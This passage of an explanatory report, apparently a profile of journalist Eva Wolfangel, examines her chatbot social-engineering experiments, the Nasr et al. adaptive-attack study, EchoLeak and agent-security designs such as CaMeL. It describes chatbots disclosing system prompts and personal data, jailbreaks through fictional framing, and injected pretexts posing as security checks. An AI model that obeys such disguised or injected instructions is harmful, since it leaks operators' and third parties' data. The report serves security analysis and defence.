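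The Dutch government kept using Webex because Cisco had closed the security gap, but it opened an investigation. Its main complaint was that it had learned of the problem from the German press, not from Cisco.

### Netzbegrünung and Wolfangel

Netzbegrünung, an association close to the German Green party, works on digital policy and technology. It argues that authorities should use open-source conferencing software, whose code anyone can inspect, so it had an interest in a story that made a closed-source American product look bad. That interest matters less because the Bundeswehr, the SPD and Cisco each confirmed the parts of the story that concerned them.

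The association noticed the guessable numbers in the Bundeswehr's system, and Wolfangel investigated the case with the association. She worked out what the numbers meant in practice by finding the Taurus meeting, visiting the meeting rooms of Gerhartz and members of the government, and asking the Bundeswehr for comment. She also informed the SPD and, before the June article, Cisco.

It is less clear who found the weaknesses in the cloud service. heise online and BornCity attribute the finding to further research by ZEIT ONLINE. But Netzbegrünung announced in the title of its own post, which BSI lists next to the ZEIT ONLINE article, that it had found weaknesses in the cloud service too. Max Pfeuffer, a member of the association's board, told Help Net Security that the method they had used to find the meetings no longer worked. It seems fair to credit the association with both technical discoveries,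 and Wolfangel with the test in which she used a list of meetings to listen in on two calls.

In both cases, the fault was repaired before the main publication, as responsible disclosure requires. Techzine nevertheless criticises ZEIT ONLINE for not answering when Cisco asked exactly how the journalists had found their first links. In Techzine's view, this made it hard for Cisco to warn its customers clearly. The objection has some force, since people who find a fault normally give the owner enough detail to reproduce it. But Cisco repaired the fault without that detail, and its warning would have had gaps anyway because it was missing logs.

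### Links to the Chaos Computer Club scene

Netzbegrünung is not part of the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), and the Webex reports are not evidence of a tie between Wolfangel and the club. The word "scene" is useful here because the community around the club is wider than its membership. The CCC mentions on its website many hackerspaces (shared workshops for people interested in technology) that either belong to it or feel connected to it through a shared hacker ethic.

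The clearest documented link is an appearance at the club's annual congress. C3VOC's *39C3*, the speaker list for the 39th congress in December 2025, shows Wolfangel with a live edition of the podcast "They Talk Tech". The guest was Anne Roth, who had spoken at the congress the year before. In CCC's *38C3*, the main programme for that congress, Roth describes many years of work in the German parliament, including for its inquiry into the NSA, the American intelligence agency, and names surveillance and digital violence among her subjects. That programme does not list Wolfangel as a speaker.

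Wolfangel's podcast recording on the 2025 list makes her a contributor to the German hacker scene's main yearly gathering. It doesn't indicate a special relationship with the club, since the list also includes crochet lessons, a noodle workshop and a meeting for owners of mechanical keyboards. Johann Rehberger, whose report had led Microsoft to restrict images in Bing Chat in 2023, is on the same list with a talk about attacks on AI agents that operate computers and write code.

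## 2024 to 2026: talking chatbots into revealing secrets

In the 2024 talk at the Swiss Cyber Storm conference, Wolfangel argued that social engineering on chatbots helps reporters because it can get a chatbot to assist with research in ways its maker didn't plan, and that it helps criminals for the same reason. Wolfangel concluded that language models will always leak data and that people will always be able to convince them to say things they aren't supposed to.

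Wolfangel's own experiments support this for some chatbots of that time. The word "always" extends the claim to every system built since, and that part depends on later research.

### What Wolfangel obtained

The conference's description of the talk and Wolfangel's slides for a May 2024 lecture to journalists list kinds of results, mostly without naming the chatbot. The only one they name is Bing Chat, since renamed Copilot. AI wrote part of the conference's description, and Wolfangel and the organisers checked it.

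| Result | Where the model could have got it | Was it secret? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | The operator's instructions at the start of the conversation | Yes, if genuine |
| Private email addresses | A web search, the training data, or a guess based on how addresses usually look | Often public but hard to find |
| Search formulas for exposed files | Published guides in the training data | No, though the files may be confidential |
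| Redacted passages | Text left in the file under the black bar, or a guess from the context | Yes, if recovered and not guessed |
| Advice on making drugs or robbing a bank | The training data | Mostly not, but the maker wanted the model to refuse |

The system prompts are the most valuable of these for journalism. Wolfangel calls some of them manipulative and says they exposed "shady activities" of the companies behind the chatbots. The description doesn't name the companies, but it raises concerns about chatbots that give therapy or medical advice without telling users how the operator has instructed them. If an operator told such a chatbot to steer unhappy users towards a paid subscription, for example, users couldn't see the instruction, but a reporter who obtained it could make it public.

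The reporter would first have to check that the model hadn't made up the instruction, since models can invent plausible system prompts. One way is to ask again in several new conversations, wording the question differently each time. The text should stay nearly the same if the prompt is genuine, but will tend to vary if the model invented it. The reporter can then ask the company about the text.

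The email addresses are a weaker example of leaking, because a chatbot with web access may have found an address on an old club page that its owner had forgotten. That still matters to the owner, because the chatbot can do in a minute a search that used to take an evening. In the slides, Wolfangel cheerfully notes that AI can make it easier to contact people, then concludes that the secret knowledge of investigative journalism is becoming available to everyone "(and er: we have a data protection problem)".

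The search formulas, known as Google Dorks, combine a search engine's ordinary commands, for example to show only spreadsheets from one organisation's website. They can turn up files that somebody put online by mistake. The chatbot supplies and explains the formula, but the exposed file was the organisation's own error, as with the guessable Webex links. At Swiss Cyber Storm, Wolfangel advised keeping secret data off the internet altogether, because someone will find it "and the bot might help them".

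Redacted passages are the most doubtful item on the list. Some offices black out a document by drawing a bar over the words, which leaves the text in the file for any program to read. If the office deleted the words, the model can only guess them from the surrounding sentences and the size of the gap, and the guess may look just as convincing. Wolfangel recommends showing redacted passages to a chatbot, but warns in the same slides that nobody will get rid of hallucinations, the false statements that models invent, and that journalists must always check the output. In an autumn 2023 interview on bpb's podcast *Künstliche Intelligenz*, Wolfangel explained that checking is hard because the models are often wrong in subtle ways and people tend to take eloquence for intelligence. A reporter should therefore treat a restored passage as a lead until the original document or a second source confirms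 it.

### Jailbreaks, system prompts and personal data

Wolfangel avoids the word "jailbreaking" and prefers to speak of convincing AI "to do what you want", reasoning that what people want is often not allowed. Her friendlier phrase covers several things that work differently and harm different people.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a jailbreak as the user working against the intent of the model's designer, usually to get material that could harm the public. Jailbreaks are possible because training a model to refuse doesn't delete what it learned earlier. The model has learned to refuse requests that look like the ones in its safety training, so a user can sometimes get around this by disguising the request, for example as a scene in a novel.

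When a chatbot discloses its system prompt, the operator loses something, but no forbidden knowledge is revealed. The model has to process the instructions to follow them, so they are available to it in every reply, and the order to keep them secret is just another instruction. The only sure protection is to put nothing in the system prompt that would do damage if it became public.

Leaks of personal data harm third parties, and the risk depends on what data the model can access. A chatbot may draw on its training data, the web, and whatever the user or a company has connected, such as a mailbox or a customer database. In 2023 researchers got ChatGPT to reproduce passages of its training data, including real people's contact details. Training data and the web mostly contain material that was public at some point, so the most serious leaks come from connected sources. An attacker can't type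 into the victim's chat, so getting data from someone else's mailbox usually requires indirect prompt injection, which the Saarbrücken group demonstrated in 2023.

This also limits the claim that chatbots will always leak "our data", because a chatbot can't reveal a document it has never had access to, however persuasive the user is.

### The ethics of deceiving a machine

Wolfangel got these results by inventing scenarios, which amounts to lying to the chatbot. The German Press Code generally forbids reporters to lie about who they are. It allows undercover research in individual cases, when the information is of special public interest and there is no other way to get it. These rules protect people, not chatbots, from being deceived by reporters.

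The abstract for the PhilTechTalks talk *Are we being manipulated by chatbots* addresses the opposite situation, in which a chatbot might manipulate a person. It argues that, strictly speaking, only persons can manipulate persons, and that the people who design and supply a chatbot are responsible for it. If so, the ethical question about Wolfangel's method is how it affects the people around the chatbot.

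The case for using deception to expose a manipulative system prompt is strong, because the operator chose to hide instructions that affect users, and users have no other way to learn of them. The case is much weaker for private email addresses, whose owners have done nothing wrong. A reporter can demonstrate the problem just as well with a consenting colleague's address.

Responsible disclosure works well when the owner can repair the fault, as Cisco could with Webex. The maker of a chatbot can block one wording of a jailbreak, but similar ones may still work, so an article that prints the exact wording helps imitators. Most readers learn as much from a description of the method, though outsiders then can't check the finding. A reasonable compromise is to give the full conversation to the maker and to an independent expert, and to print only what readers need. These concerns don't apply to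 a manipulative system prompt, because its wording is what the article is reporting.

### Wolfangel's work in 2025 and 2026

Most of the later work traceable to Wolfangel is about other subjects. The translated articles on Worldcrunch, a site that publishes foreign journalism in English, cover Russian cyberattacks before the German election of February 2025, European technology rules, and a study of how AI is changing spoken language. Wolfangel's speaker profile for the 2026 conference of Netzwerk Recherche, the German association of investigative journalists, gives a biography but no topic.

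On 9 November 2025, ZEIT ONLINE published "Sogar die Macher wissen nicht, wie ihr Chatbot reagiert" (Even the makers don't know how their chatbot will react). The summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, *Sogar die Macher wissen nicht, wie ihr Chatbot reagiert* (2025), names no author, so Wolfangel's byline is unconfirmed. The article is also about a different subject from this section. In it, the institute's researcher Mengchen Dong warns that young people are becoming emotionally attached to chatbots and confiding in them. Dong is concerned that a chatbot could reinforce negative feelings when it should direct the user to help, although what users confide would also be sensitive if it leaked.

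At the re:publica conference in Berlin in spring 2024, Wolfangel asked whether the "black box" of language models was a pretence that let technology companies keep up the myth of approaching superintelligence, according to re:publica's *#rp24 speaker Eva Wolfangel* (2024). Her question concerned models much weaker than those of late 2026.

### How far "always" holds

The best test of Wolfangel's claim is the study by Nasr and colleagues from October 2025. Its 14 authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Florian Tramèr, who in 2023 had predicted a security disaster. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these, the originally reported attack success rate was close to zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12 defences.

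The difference lies in how the attacker behaves. Developers had typically tested a defence against a fixed list of known attacks, which is a bit like testing a lock only with keys that someone has already reported stolen. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence. Their automated versions repeat a loop:

1. Propose several candidate texts.
2. Score how close each came to the goal.
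3. Select the most promising ones.
4. Update the method for producing candidates, and start again.

Two of the defences are meant to keep the model focused on the user's request. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the request after the untrusted material. In a test with simulated agents, the fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against both defences. One successful text presented the attacker's task as a security check that the agent had to complete before it could help the user. Human con artists use the same kind of pretext, so the example fits Wolfangel's comparison with social engineering.

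More than 500 people took part in an online competition, and together they found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching. They succeeded in every scenario they were given, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

However, Nasr and colleagues don't report what resources a successful attack requires. They gave the attacker plenty of computing power, and in some tests full knowledge of the model, because they wanted to know whether a defence can be broken at all. They also tested each defence on its own, whereas a company can combine several and block accounts that keep trying.

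Chatbot makers have a case here, because old attacks often fail on newer systems and finding new ones can take a lot of work. One well-known automated method uses 256,000 queries (500 rounds of 512) to produce a single short string of text. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that new safeguards had cut the success rate of its test attacks on a browser agent from 23.6 to 11.2 percent. In November 2025 it reported a rate of about 1 percent for a newer model, against an attacker program that adapted its attempts. The two tests differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest real progress.

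A low success rate for attacks may still not be enough to make a system secure. If each attempt works with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a hypothetical *p* of 1 percent, an attacker has a 63 percent chance of succeeding within 100 attempts and a 99 percent chance within 500. At 0.1 percent, the chance within 100 attempts is only about 10 percent. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker learns from failures and a provider may notice them, but the calculation explains why makers can point to how rarely a single attempt works while critics use the same figures to warn about what a patient attacker can eventually do.

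OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, would probably never be fully solved. Wolfangel's claim therefore holds up well if it means that a determined person can usually make a chatbot say something it shouldn't, though nobody has proved that this must be true of every future model. "Always leak" is too strong a description of ordinary use, because most conversations contain no attack and most known attacks now fail.

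### Limiting what an agent may do

The risks are greater with AI agents, which can open web pages, send mail or run code. In an interview with Max Planck Forschung (2026), the computer scientist Krishna Gummadi explains that an AI model is completely inactive on its own and that the computing environment around it is what matters. Users can give an agent access to everything on their phone or computer. *Whispers in the Machine* (2026), a paper from the research centre CISPA, warns that malicious instructions in a connected service can then give an attacker a direct path to sensitive data.

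Because the environment is ordinary software, programmers can set fixed limits there instead of relying on the model to resist persuasion. An outsider can generally steal data through an agent only if the agent can read private material, read text the outsider has written, and send something out. An agent that summarises a mailbox can do the first two. If it can't send mail or load web addresses, a malicious email can still distort the summary but can't extract the mailbox's contents.

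A more flexible design uses two models. One sees only the user's request and writes a plan. The other reads the untrusted emails or web pages but can't use any tools. Ordinary code carries out the plan and checks each step against rules, such as one that allows the agent to send a contract only to people who already have access to it. Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich published a design of this kind, called CaMeL, in 2025. In CaMeL, a malicious email or web page may still mislead the second model, but it can't add a step to the plan.

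Strict separation makes an agent less useful. Someone who tells it to "do what the email from the landlord says" wants it to take instructions from the email, which the separation prevents. The rules also need to be complete. DFN-CERT (2026), the security team of the German research network, explains the danger to institutions using EchoLeak, an attack that security researchers made public in June 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot send out internal data without a click from the user. Microsoft already allowed images to load only from trusted addresses, the same kind of rule that had stopped an attack on Bing Chat in 2023. The researchers got around it by sending the data through one of Microsoft's own trusted services. Microsoft closed the gap before the researchers published the attack.

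Euro Security's *Prompt injections remain the Achilles' heel of autonomous AI agents* (2026) reports that researchers at the technology company Thales showed they could compromise the open-source agent OpenClaw with manipulated message objects whose commands a human user would hardly notice. Bruce Schneier had already made the general point in a passage that Willison (2025) quoted in August 2025: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." That is still a fair description of agents with wide permissions and access to the open internet, but it is too pessimistic for a narrow agent that cannot send data out.

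### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about 6.3 billion dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. According to Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, they used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and an internal AI tool. That account doesn't establish that anybody took over the AI tool with text that it treated as instructions, so the evidence doesn't support counting the theft as the largest prompt injection so far.

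A simpler possibility is that hackers who get into an engineer's computer or account can use the engineer's AI tools directly. Their instructions would appear to come from an authorised employee, so they would not have to trick the model. Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* that Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn the credentials of affected engineers. That would fit stolen access, although a company would probably do the same after a prompt injection.

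The headline of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, attributes the hack to vibe coding, the practice of letting AI write software from loose descriptions. It leaves out the fake job interview, which was traditional social engineering aimed at a person. A cyber expert interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* sees a risk in both fake interviews and poor security for AI at work.
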